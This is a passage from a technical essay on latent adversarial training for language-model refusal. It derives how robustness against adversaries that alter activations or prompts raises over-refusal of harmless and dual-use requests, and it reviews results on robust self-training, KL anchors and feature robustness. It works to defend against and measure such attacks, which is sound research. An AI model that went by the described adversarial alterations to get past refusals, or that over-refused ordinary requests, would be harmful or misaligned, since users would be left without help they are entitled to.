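Here I is the identity matrix. The number τ is 0 without an adversary and grows with the radius. The model refuses a request with activations x when wᵀx is positive. With Φ again for the share of a standard Gaussian below a given value, the error rates are

$$\text{clean error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right),\qquad \text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^{\top}\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right).$$

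In a simple example, two features have means μ = (2, 0.5) and variances of 1 and 0.04. The second feature is the better predictor despite its smaller mean, because its standard deviation is only 0.2. Used alone, it gives an error of 0.6%, against 2.3% for the first. But a change of size 1 can move the second feature from 0.5 to −0.5.

The ordinary direction is Σ⁻¹μ = (2, 12.5), which gives the second feature more than six times the weight of the first. For a radius of 1, τ‖w‖ must equal 1, and trial and error gives τ ≈ 0.785. Then w = (2/1.785, 0.5/0.825) ≈ (1.12, 0.61), so the second feature has about half the weight of the first. The clean error rises from 0.07% to 1.2%, and the robust error falls from 77% to 13%. The table repeats the calculation for other radii.

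| Radius | τ | Clean error, robust classifier | Robust error, ordinary classifier | Robust error, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 0.037 | 0.11% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.47% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0.785 | 1.2% | 77% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 2.43 | 1.5% | 99.7% | 28% |

The clean error rises quickly at first and then levels off. As τ grows, Σ matters less in the formula and w turns towards μ. A classifier that uses the direction μ has a clean error of 1.7% in this example, and the robust classifier's clean error cannot exceed that at any radius below the length of μ. Since μ is half the difference between the two class means, it points along the refusal direction. The permanent loss is therefore at most the clean error of a classifier that uses only the refusal direction minus that of the best linear classifier, and calculating this ceiling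 requires neither τ nor the radius.

The ceiling doesn't hold when the adversary alters only harmful requests, because the threshold then moves too. With equal weights, only the distance between the shifted means matters. The best direction is therefore the same as for an adversary that alters both harmful and harmless requests within half the radius, and over-refusal equals the robust error against that adversary. With a radius of 1, over-refusal in this example is 3.8%, compared with 0.07% without an adversary.

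In the two-sided case, the permanent loss is zero when Σ is a multiple of the identity, σ²I. The robust direction is then μ/(σ²+τ), which is parallel to μ for every τ. If both features in the example had a variance of 1, the clean error would be 2.0% with or without adversarial training. That is higher than any clean error in the table, so zero loss doesn't imply an accurate classifier. Kumano proves that the loss is zero if and only if μ lies entirely in directions with the same variance. Real activations are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, so some loss is likely under the Gaussian model, though it may be tiny.

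The loss also disappears if the adversary's limit has the same shape as the data. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if we measure an alteration in units of the data's spread in each direction, the same classifier is best at every radius. This kind of limit protects the second feature in the example because a move of 0.2 there counts as much as a move of 1 in the first feature. It should therefore reduce the clean loss in LAT. Casper and colleagues tried a similar distance and saw no clear difference, which suggests either that this source of loss was small in their models or that their tests could not detect it. An attacker who writes text isn't bound by this limit, so a gain in clean accuracy could come with some loss of robustness to real attacks.

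### Unequal classes

With unequal classes, a permanent loss appears even when Σ is the identity. Let π be the share of harmful requests, or their share of the total weight in the loss, and let q be the natural logarithm of (1−π)/π. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best classifier under two-sided attack refuses when

$$x^{\top}\mu\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right) > \frac{q}{2}.$$

The direction is still μ, but the adversary multiplies the effect of the imbalance by 1/(1−ε/‖μ‖). The effect doubles when ε is half the length of μ.

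Their example has a mean of length 1, a radius of 0.5 and a rare class that makes up 20% of the data. By their formula, switching from the ordinary classifier to the robust one raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. The change in clean error is much larger in the rare class, where it rises from 38% to 65%, while in the common class it falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. When two-sided training on mostly harmless data lowers over-refusal, the model therefore also misses more unaltered harmful requests.

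Dobriban and colleagues also show that for any classifier in this setting, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and robust error, so a larger network has no advantage.

For a forecast, it helps to have one formula that covers unequal classes, unequal variances and one-sided attacks. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the robust error of any linear classifier under an ℓ∞ adversary, with a threshold and unequal classes. Replacing its ℓ1 norm with the L2 length adapts it to LAT. If the model refuses when wᵀx + b is positive, then

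$$\text{robust error}=\pi\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-w^{\top}\mu+\varepsilon\|w\|-b}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)+(1-\pi)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-w^{\top}\mu+\varepsilon\|w\|+b}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right).$$

The first term counts missed harmful requests, and the second counts refused harmless ones. For a one-sided attack, the second term has no ε‖w‖. A numerical search over w and b then gives the best classifier, and setting ε to 0 in both terms gives its clean error.

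### Classes that are far apart

All the losses so far come from distributions whose classes overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that real image classes don't overlap, so the trade-off is not inherent. The paper calls a distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and proves that some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy at radius r on any such distribution.

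The proof constructs a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class. Each example starts at least 2r from every other class, so after an alteration of size r it is still at least r from those classes and at most r from its own. The classifier therefore keeps the right label, except possibly when both distances are exactly r.

Yang and colleagues measured the gap in four image datasets. They used the ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

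| Dataset | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training sets | Twice the usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Every gap is more than twice the usual radius. For SVHN, this holds only after removing three of 73,257 examples, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few such examples. The argument depends on the radius. At 0.4, where Tramèr and colleagues changed the true labels of handwritten digits, the required gap is 0.8, and the closest pair of MNIST training images is closer than that.

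Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the artificial distribution are not separated. The weak features are Gaussian, so every value can occur in both classes, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. The theorem also requires a perturbation radius at least twice the mean of a weak feature, whereas the radii usually used for images are small compared with the gaps between classes.

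If a perfect robust classifier exists, trained networks must lose accuracy for some other reason. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of unaltered training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of test pictures, while the ordinary network scored 100% and 93.8%. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped most on SVHN, where it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the 96.7% of ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout reached 86.4%, still more than seven points below the ordinary one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

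The separation theorem is sound, but it requires a gap between the full distributions. The measurements are weaker evidence of that gap than they look, because a finite sample can only show that no close pair has turned up yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must at least be too rare to matter on the test set.

In high dimensions, samples from two classes can be far apart even when the classes overlap completely. If we draw 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples from the same Gaussian, with 4,096 independent features of variance 1, the closest pair from different classes will be about 85 apart. We could wrongly conclude from this gap that a perfect robust classifier exists at a radius of 40, when no classifier can beat guessing even without an adversary. The effect is weaker in real images because pixels vary together, but it doesn't disappear.

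Uncertain labels are another problem. A picture of the back of an animal might show a cat or a dog, but the dataset records only one answer. Requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood mixes the labels of nearby examples, which raises the lowest achievable error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, account for this uncertainty and calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. Certified robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which a proof guarantees the right answer within the radius. The best method they cite had reached 62.84% by 2023. Their limit depends on an estimate of how uncertain the labels are, so it is less certain than a theorem about a known distribution. Zhang and Evans (2021) offer indirect support in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, where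 they find that the regions in which leading models make errors tend to have much more uncertain labels than randomly chosen regions.

According to *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), even when labels are certain, a radius slightly above the separation limit can make a very different classifier optimal. A forecast made at one radius may therefore fail at a slightly larger one.

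### Dual-use requests

For refusal, the separation argument is most plausible when the requests are clear-cut. A request for a cake recipe and one for help with a violent crime differ in topic, wording and purpose. A model can answer the first and refuse the second with no permanent loss if their activations are far enough apart. The distance must be more than the radius if the adversary alters only harmful requests, and more than twice the radius if it alters both kinds. Chat models already handle most clear requests correctly, so their activations must distinguish the two kinds, but this doesn't show how far apart those activations are.

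Dual-use requests, by contrast, ask for information that serves both harmless and harmful purposes, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A worried parent and a poisoner could type the same words. With no other context, the two requests produce identical activations, so the gap is zero at every layer. Some error is then unavoidable even without an adversary, and adversarial training can add to it.

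Suppose 40 users send the same question, 30 for harmless purposes and 10 for harmful ones. If all errors count equally, the best ordinary model answers, because answering causes 10 errors and refusing would cause 30. Suppose also that the activations of 25 clearly harmful requests lie within the radius of this question. If the model answers, the adversary can move all 25 onto the same point and get answers to them too. Answering then causes 35 errors and refusing still causes 30, so the best robust model refuses. Clean errors on the question rise from 10 to 30. More data would multiply every count by the same factor, so the best robust model would still refuse.

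The trainer can still choose which requests the loss affects. If each harmless request counts double, the penalty is 60 for refusing and still 35 for answering, so the best model answers again and gives up protection for the 25 clearly harmful requests.

More information about each request could reduce a loss that more training data would not. Earlier messages or an operator's description of the service may reveal the user's purpose, which can separate activations that would otherwise coincide. An adversary that can alter the positions carrying this information may be able to erase it.

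A partial answer, such as a safety warning without quantities, is often the best response to a dual-use request. A three-class example from Dobriban and colleagues suggests that robust training could remove this option. The classes lie along a line, with 30% of the data in the middle class and 35% in each outer one. An ordinary classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but at a large enough perturbation radius, the best robust classifier never predicts it. This change can be abrupt. If requests that deserve a partial answer lie between clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones, a model could likewise start giving only full answers and refusals. Forecasts should therefore count partial answers separately.

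### Estimating the loss from activations

The Gaussian calculation requires estimates of μ and Σ from the model before training:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests that match in style, length and topic as closely as possible, and add a separate set of dual-use requests. Use the chat formatting planned for training.
2. Record the activations at the layer that the adversary will alter, at a fixed position such as the last token of the prompt.
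3. Subtract the midpoint of the two class means from every vector. The harmful mean is then μ.
4. Estimate Σ from the deviations of each request from its own class mean, pooled over both classes.
5. Find τ by trial for the planned radius, and calculate the clean error with and without the adversary. For one-sided training, search over the direction and threshold in the general formula instead.
6. Apply both classifiers to requests not used in the estimates, and compare their actual errors with the calculated ones.

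The covariance matrix is the hardest part to estimate. With 4,096 features, fewer than 4,096 requests leave some directions with no measured variance. If the class means also differ in those directions, the ordinary classifier appears perfect. Dan and colleagues prove that for the classifier built from estimated means and covariances, the excess robust error shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. This ratio is about 4 at 1,000 requests and falls to 0.1 at about 41,000. Keeping only the few dozen directions with the most variance stabilizes the estimate, but may discard narrow features like the second one in the worked example, which are the main source of the loss.

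Adding τI to Σ makes the robust direction much less sensitive to these errors than the ordinary one. In the worked example, suppose the estimated standard deviation of the second feature is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The calculated error of the ordinary classifier falls from 0.07% to less than one in ten million, while the clean error of the robust classifier falls only from 1.2% to 1.1%. The predicted loss is about 1.1 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio of the two errors is wrong by a factor of thousands, so forecasting the difference in percentage points is safer.

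The Gaussian model also makes assumptions that may not hold. Harmful and harmless requests may have different covariances, and real distributions may have more extreme values than a Gaussian, which matters when the predicted errors are small. If most harmful examples are blunt commands, μ will partly measure bluntness. LAT usually alters many token positions and several layers, so an estimate from one position and one layer underestimates the adversary's power. Like activation norms, μ and Σ can also drift during training.

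A method from Bhagoji and colleagues avoids the Gaussian assumption. It starts with k harmful and k harmless requests and marks every harmful-harmless pair that the adversary could make indistinguishable. These pairs are at most ε apart if the adversary alters only harmful requests, or at most 2ε apart if it alters both kinds. The method then uses standard matching software to find the largest set of marked pairs in which no request appears twice. Each pair forces at least one error, so m pairs imply an average robust error of at least m/(2k) on this sample.

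Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 images from each of two classes. Trained networks had higher robust error than the calculated minimum, and the gap grew with the radius. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training failed to converge above an L2 radius of 1.5. The calculated minimum therefore underestimates the robust error that training will reach, and it does not directly apply to over-refusal.

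The matching method can also mislead in high dimensions, where a small sample may contain no close pairs even if the classes overlap. One check is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels and repeat the calculation. If the shuffled classes look just as far apart, the measured gap is not evidence of separation. Running the method on the dual-use requests alone is more informative, because close pairs are most likely there and a sample of ordinary chat data may contain very few such requests.

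## Estimate the loss caused by too little data

Unlimited data would remove part of the clean loss. This part arises because many different models fit a finite training set equally well, and adversarial training can favour one that does worse on new harmless requests. Vision robustness theory includes results on how much data robust accuracy requires, and separate results on how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy when data are scarce. The results on robust accuracy are better known but of little use for predicting the loss of capability.

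### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues compare ordinary and robust learning on two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its d entries have a typical size of 1. Each feature varies around its mean with a standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). With a single labelled example, the learner can then very likely reach a clean error of at most 1% by using the example, multiplied by its label, as the weight vector w.

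When d = 4,096 and σ = 5.2, a single feature is nearly useless because its noise is five times its mean. But for a new example of the positive class, the total score wᵀx has a mean of about 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 1,760, so it has the wrong sign only 1% of the time.

An ℓ∞ adversary that can change each feature by up to 0.25 does the most damage by moving every feature against its weight. This lowers the score by about 4,320, which is 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The drop exceeds the mean score, so the robust error is 55%. Most of the weight vector is noise from the single training example, and this noise increases the sum of the absolute weights, which lets the adversary lower the score further. Averaging five examples removes enough noise to reduce the robust error to 0.8%.

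Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples n needed for a low robust error lies between two limits, where c and c′ are constants:

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

In the example, ε²√d is 4, close to the five examples that were enough.

The lower limit applies to every learning method. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z. If every entry of z is within ε of zero, the adversary can subtract z from new examples of one class and add it to new examples of the other. As far as the learner can tell, both classes are then centred on zero, so no classifier can beat guessing. With more examples, z grows until the adversary can no longer cancel it.

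Experiments on images agree with the direction of this result. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified almost all training images under attack, but only 47% of test images under attack.

### Why the hidden size gives no forecast

The theorem gives the number of examples needed for robust accuracy. In its setting, the same averaging rule works for both ordinary and robust learning, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. A hidden size of 4,096 gives √d = 64, but even if this meant that LAT needed up to 64 times as much data as refusal training, that would not be a loss of capability.

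The norm matters too. Against an L2 adversary with a radius of 1, the one-example classifier above has a robust error of 1.6%, barely more than its clean error. At a radius of 16, equivalent to changing all 4,096 features by 0.25, the same rule needs about seven examples to reduce the robust error to 1%. The hidden size is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine by itself how much data is needed.

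The factor √d also depends on how the means and the noise scale with the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the dimension so that one example is barely enough for ordinary learning. If σ were 1 instead of 5.2, a single example would give almost perfect robust accuracy against the ℓ∞ adversary in the same 4,096 dimensions. In a language model, pretraining determines how far apart harmful and harmless requests are and how much they vary, and nothing suggests that these quantities follow the same scaling.

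A chat model's refusal direction is also prior knowledge, which Schmidt and colleagues say could let a learner escape their bound.

The constants would be a problem even if all the assumptions held. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the lower limit with explicit constants. For 4,096 dimensions and a task learnable from one example, the limit is about a quarter of an example at a radius of 0.5, so it rules out nothing. At a radius of 0.25, it would exceed one example only above roughly 3.8 million dimensions.

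For some data distributions, robust learning needs no more data than standard learning. Schmidt and colleagues also study features that are always +1 or −1. Rounding each altered feature to the nearer of these values undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning, as it is for standard learning. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the data that networks needed for robustness on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how data affect robustness. Most of their proofs use simple artificial distributions like these, and most of their experiments use only images.

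### More data can first widen the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that the clean loss can grow before it shrinks as the training set gets larger. They use Gaussian classes with independent features, an ℓ∞ adversary and a linear model with bounded weights. Their loss function is the negative of the label times the score, so it depends on the size of the score as well as whether its sign is correct.

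We can consider each feature separately in this setting. The ordinary learner reverses the feature's sign for one class, averages the feature over the training examples, and gives it the largest allowed weight, with the sign of that average. The robust learner does the same if the average is larger than ε in magnitude. If it is smaller, the robust learner gives the feature no weight, because the adversary could reverse the average's sign.

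With one or two examples, the average is mostly noise, so the ordinary learner gains little by using the feature. With more examples, the average usually has the right sign but can still fall below ε by chance, in which case the robust learner discards a feature that the ordinary learner uses well. If the true mean is above ε, the average eventually stays above ε as data are added, and both learners use the feature. For a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and a radius of 0.5, the gap in clean loss between the learners is about ten times as large at 16 examples as at one, but only about twice as large at 64 as at one. If the true mean is below ε, more data make the robust learner more likely to discard the feature, and the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

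For identical features with mean μ above ε, Chen, Min and colleagues prove that the gap is still growing at any training-set size below

$$\max\left\{\tfrac32,\; 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

This number grows without limit as ε approaches μ. Near that boundary, a trainer could keep adding data and see the loss only grow, even though the loss would eventually disappear with enough data.

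These formulas do not give a percentage loss for LAT, since they concern a linear loss and an ℓ∞ adversary. But they suggest that the loss in a pilot run may be temporary even if the gap between training with and without an adversary is wider at 2,000 requests than at 1,000. The growing loss that Tsipras and colleagues saw as they added images might also have been temporary.

### How correct examples can raise clean error

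Adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs even when a perfect robust model exists, which is surprising because the altered examples it adds are correctly labelled. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report that both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. The loss therefore appears only on new images, and a lack of capacity does not explain it. The loss shrank as they used more of the training set.

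Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that the same thing can happen in linear regression, even with no noise and no wrong labels. The small example below works the same way as theirs.

Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three features with true weights (1, 0, 1). The training set has one example, (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, which is (0, 0, 1). An adversary then changes the example to (1, 1, 0), and the trainer adds this altered example with its right answer, which is still 1. The third weight stays correct, so any error comes from the first two.

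Let the average square of the first feature over all inputs be 1 and that of the second be 9, with no correlation between features. These averages are called second moments, and here they form the matrix Σ = diag(1, 9). The clean error, measured as the average squared mistake, is

$$(\theta_1-1)^2 + 9\,\theta_2^2.$$

Before adversarial training, the first two weights are (0, 0) and the error is 1. The altered example requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are (0.5, 0.5). They raise the error to 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. Fitting a correct example moves the first weight halfway to its true value, but it also gives weight to an irrelevant feature. The second change adds more error than the first removes because the irrelevant feature is usually large.

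If we add a second altered example, (1, −1, 0) with answer 1, the two constraints together force the weights to (1, 0), and the error falls to zero. The error goes from 1 to 2.5 to 0, so here too the altered examples increase the error before they reduce it.

The general theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues splits the change in error into a gain and a possible cost. Let v be the part of the true weights that the new examples teach the model, and u the part it still doesn't know. The fall in clean error is

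$$v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,u^{\top}\Sigma v.$$

In the worked case, v = (0.5, 0.5) and u = (0.5, −0.5). The gain is 2.5 and the second term is −4, so the error rises by 1.5. With these vectors, correct extra examples raise the clean error only when the second feature's second moment is more than three times the first's. The second term is zero if all features have the same second moment and are uncorrelated, or if the training examples leave nothing unknown. In either case, correct extra examples cannot raise the clean error.

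R2D2's refusals of blunt but harmless commands may be a mistake of this kind. If the first feature marks harmful intent and the second marks bluntness, a command that is both harmful and blunt doesn't show which feature is the reason to refuse, and a small weight change may make refusal depend on both.

Adversarial training can improve accuracy even when data are scarce. If the robust solution is also the simplest one, requiring the network to give the same answer when an example changes slightly removes noise. In their 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean error on handwritten digits, especially when there were few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues had found that it raised clean error on the same digits with the full training set. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the networks were initialised.

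### Robust self-training

The smallest weights were a poor choice in the worked case because the rule ignored which features are large in real inputs. Unlabelled inputs supply this information. Suppose the trainer fits the altered example as before, but among all the solutions picks the one whose answers on unlabelled inputs stay closest to those of the first model. The first model had weights (0, 0), so the task is now to minimise

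$$\theta_1^2 + 9\,\theta_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_1+\theta_2=1.$$

The solution is (0.9, 0.1), with a clean error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. The first model had an error of 1, so the new one is more accurate on unaltered inputs, and it also fits the altered example. No one had to label the additional inputs.

Robust self-training applies the same idea to classifiers. It trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses that model to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and then runs adversarial training on both sets together.

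Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, robust self-training never makes clean error higher than that of the first model, and makes robust error equal to clean error. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The right answer is an exact linear function of the features, without noise.
- The first model fits every labelled example exactly.
- No allowed alteration changes the right answer.
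- The supply of unlabelled inputs is unlimited, so Σ is known exactly.

The proof resembles Pythagoras' theorem. The true weights satisfy every constraint that robust training imposes. Robust self-training finds the weights nearest to the first model's among all those that satisfy the constraints, with distance measured through Σ. The first model's squared distance from the true weights is therefore the sum of the squared distance that self-training moves it and the squared distance that remains. In the worked case, the total is 1, of which self-training covers 0.9 and 0.1 remains.

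Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 from a larger dataset, using a classifier to select those that resembled its ten classes. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images to compare clean and robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
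| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Stable answers under attack, no clean labels on the new images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. It was still 3.4 points below ordinary training and 4.6 points below ordinary self-training. The second gap is a fairer measure of the loss caused by the adversary, because both self-training methods used the same images. Training only for stable answers on the new images gave lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, so the first model's labels seem important for preserving ordinary behaviour.

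The labels do not need to be perfect. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images without their true labels and raised clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1% and robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels instead added less than half a point to either score. Carmon and colleagues also prove that all of the additional data needed for robustness in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model can be unlabelled.

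In their theory, the relevance of the inputs matters more than whether they are labelled. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, meaning that it carries any information about the classes, the trainer needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs and therefore 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If one input in ten is relevant, the total is a hundred times larger. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, robustness still improved noticeably when only half the images in a collection were relevant.

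### The KL penalty as a counterpart in LAT

Some LAT recipes already contain something close to robust self-training. For Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues penalised the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, between the original model and the new one on harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. They found that this generally worked better than mixing in ordinary training on UltraChat answers, as they had done for Llama-2. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* applies such a penalty at every token of the answers to 4,500 ordinary prompts and 200 borderline ones.

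The original model corresponds to the first classifier, and its predictions replace the labels, so nobody has to write answers to the harmless prompts, which are plentiful. The mathematics also matches when training changes the weights by a small vector Δ, because the average KL divergence is then approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the model's predictions on those prompts. It takes the place of Σ, so weight changes that affect common harmless answers increase the divergence more than others do. A penalty on the size of Δ alone would ignore this difference, as the smallest-weights rule does.

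Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested how much such an anchor matters. Their adversary alters the text of harmful requests, not activations. A frozen copy of the model, given the unaltered request, supplies the target for the attacked model. It also supplies the targets on harmless UltraChat prompts. The undefended Llama-3-8B complied with 80.0% of XSTest's harmless requests. After one round of training with the anchor, it complied with 75.6%; without the anchor, it complied with none. A separate model, trained on fixed refusals, complied with 40.4% with a different anchor and 1.2% without it.

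This kind of anchor is limited by the quality of its teacher, the frozen copy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues excluded harmful requests that the frozen copy answered, and in their main Llama runs they gave it an extra instruction to refuse. If the teacher already refuses harmless prompts too often, the model trained to match it will too.

One-sided LAT also omits a step of robust self-training, which alters the unlabelled inputs too. The target-free method of Chen and colleagues is closer in this respect because it alters harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. It finds the alterations using only the harmful prompts, and it uses 1,000 UltraChat prompts as benign data.

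The theorem's guarantee does not hold for any of these methods. A language model is not linear in its weights, so the approximation with F fails once the weights move far enough. The penalty is also only one term in the loss, and a strong adversarial term can outweigh it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace the frozen copy with the latest model after each round. Under the linear theorem this would be harmless, because clean error could not rise from one round to the next. But after seven rounds, their Llama model complied with only 44.0% of the XSTest requests.

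### Harmless prompts that miss the borderline

Using unlabelled data can increase the error when the harmless prompts include few requests near the border with harmful ones. In a variant of the worked case, the true second moments are still diag(1, 9), but the unlabelled prompts rarely contain the second feature, so their second moments are diag(1, 0.1). The method then penalizes the second feature less than the first, and the solution is about (0.09, 0.91). Its clean error on the true distribution is 8.3, compared with 2.5 for the smallest-weights rule, which uses no unlabelled data.

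Now let a share of the unlabelled prompts come from the true distribution.

| Share of prompts from the true distribution | First two weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0.09, 0.91) | 8.3 |
| 4% | (0.31, 0.69) | 4.7 |
| 10% | (0.50, 0.50) | 2.5 |
| 50% | (0.82, 0.18) | 0.3 |
| 100% | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.1 |

Adding more prompts from the same mixture would not improve any row, because every row already assumes an unlimited number of them. The numbers depend on the chosen second moments and are not estimates for a real model.

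Akhondzadeh and colleagues found the same kind of gap between general ability and compliance with borderline requests. Their Qwen model, anchored on UltraChat alone, lost less than one point on MMLU, but its compliance on XSTest fell from 84.0% to 31.2%. Refusals rose from 8% to 68% on harmless requests with double meanings, such as everyday uses of "kill", and from 4% to 64% on figurative language. They also tested a publicly released LAT version of Llama-3-8B. Its MMLU score was 61.9%, compared with 63.8% for the original, and its XSTest compliance was 52.8%, compared with 80.0%. All these comparisons are with the original chat models, so they include any effect of refusal training itself.

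The absence of borderline prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the 1,000 anchor prompts in the main Llama runs that ended at 44.0% were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Too few borderline prompts, too little weight on the anchor, repeated rounds and a permanent loss could each have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

### How much of a loss more data can remove

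More data can remove over-refusal that arises because the training set didn't show whether certain features indicate harm, provided the new prompts contain those features and the teacher answers them well. The same is true of losses of knowledge or answer quality if the harmless prompts exercise the abilities at risk. More data cannot remove errors on harmful and harmless requests that the adversary can make indistinguishable, or the threshold shift that is optimal under a one-sided attack.

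A first check is to compare over-refusal on the harmless training prompts with over-refusal on new prompts of the same kind. If the model answers nearly all the training prompts but refuses many new ones, too little data is the likely cause. If it also refuses many of the training prompts, adding more probably won't help.

Pilot runs at several dataset sizes can then give a rough estimate. Each size needs runs with and without the adversary, and the numbers of harmful and harmless examples should increase in proportion. Suppose the over-refusal gap is 6 percentage points with 2,500 examples, 4 points with 5,000 and 3 points with 10,000. These values fit a permanent loss of 2 points plus a temporary loss that halves whenever the data double. Doubling the data again should therefore reduce the gap to 2.5 points, and no amount of similar data should bring it below 2.

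The halving of the temporary part is only a convenient assumption, and the third size tests it. If the gap is still widening, the pilot runs cannot support an extrapolation. Repeating the largest run with the same number of prompts but a larger share of borderline ones shows whether the estimated 2 points are permanent or come from prompts the data didn't cover.

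## Identify which features the model stops using

Pilot runs can measure how much over-refusal adversarial training adds. To explain the increase and tell whether other abilities are at risk, we also need to know which features the model stops using. According to image research, an adversarially trained network stops using features that the adversary can reverse, and its accuracy falls if those features were useful.

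### Training sets with only some of the features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst alteration within the radius:

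$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds, because either one lowers the loss.

To separate them, Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. They made the robust version in four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 radius of 0.5.
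2. For each training picture, choose another picture at random as a starting point.
3. Change the pixels of the starting picture until the network's last hidden layer produces nearly the same activations as it does for the original.
4. Give the result the original picture's label.

The starting picture is unrelated to the label, so the features that still predict the label are mainly those the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network to make a non-robust version of the dataset. They then trained new networks on each version, without an adversary, and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

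| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust version | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust version | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

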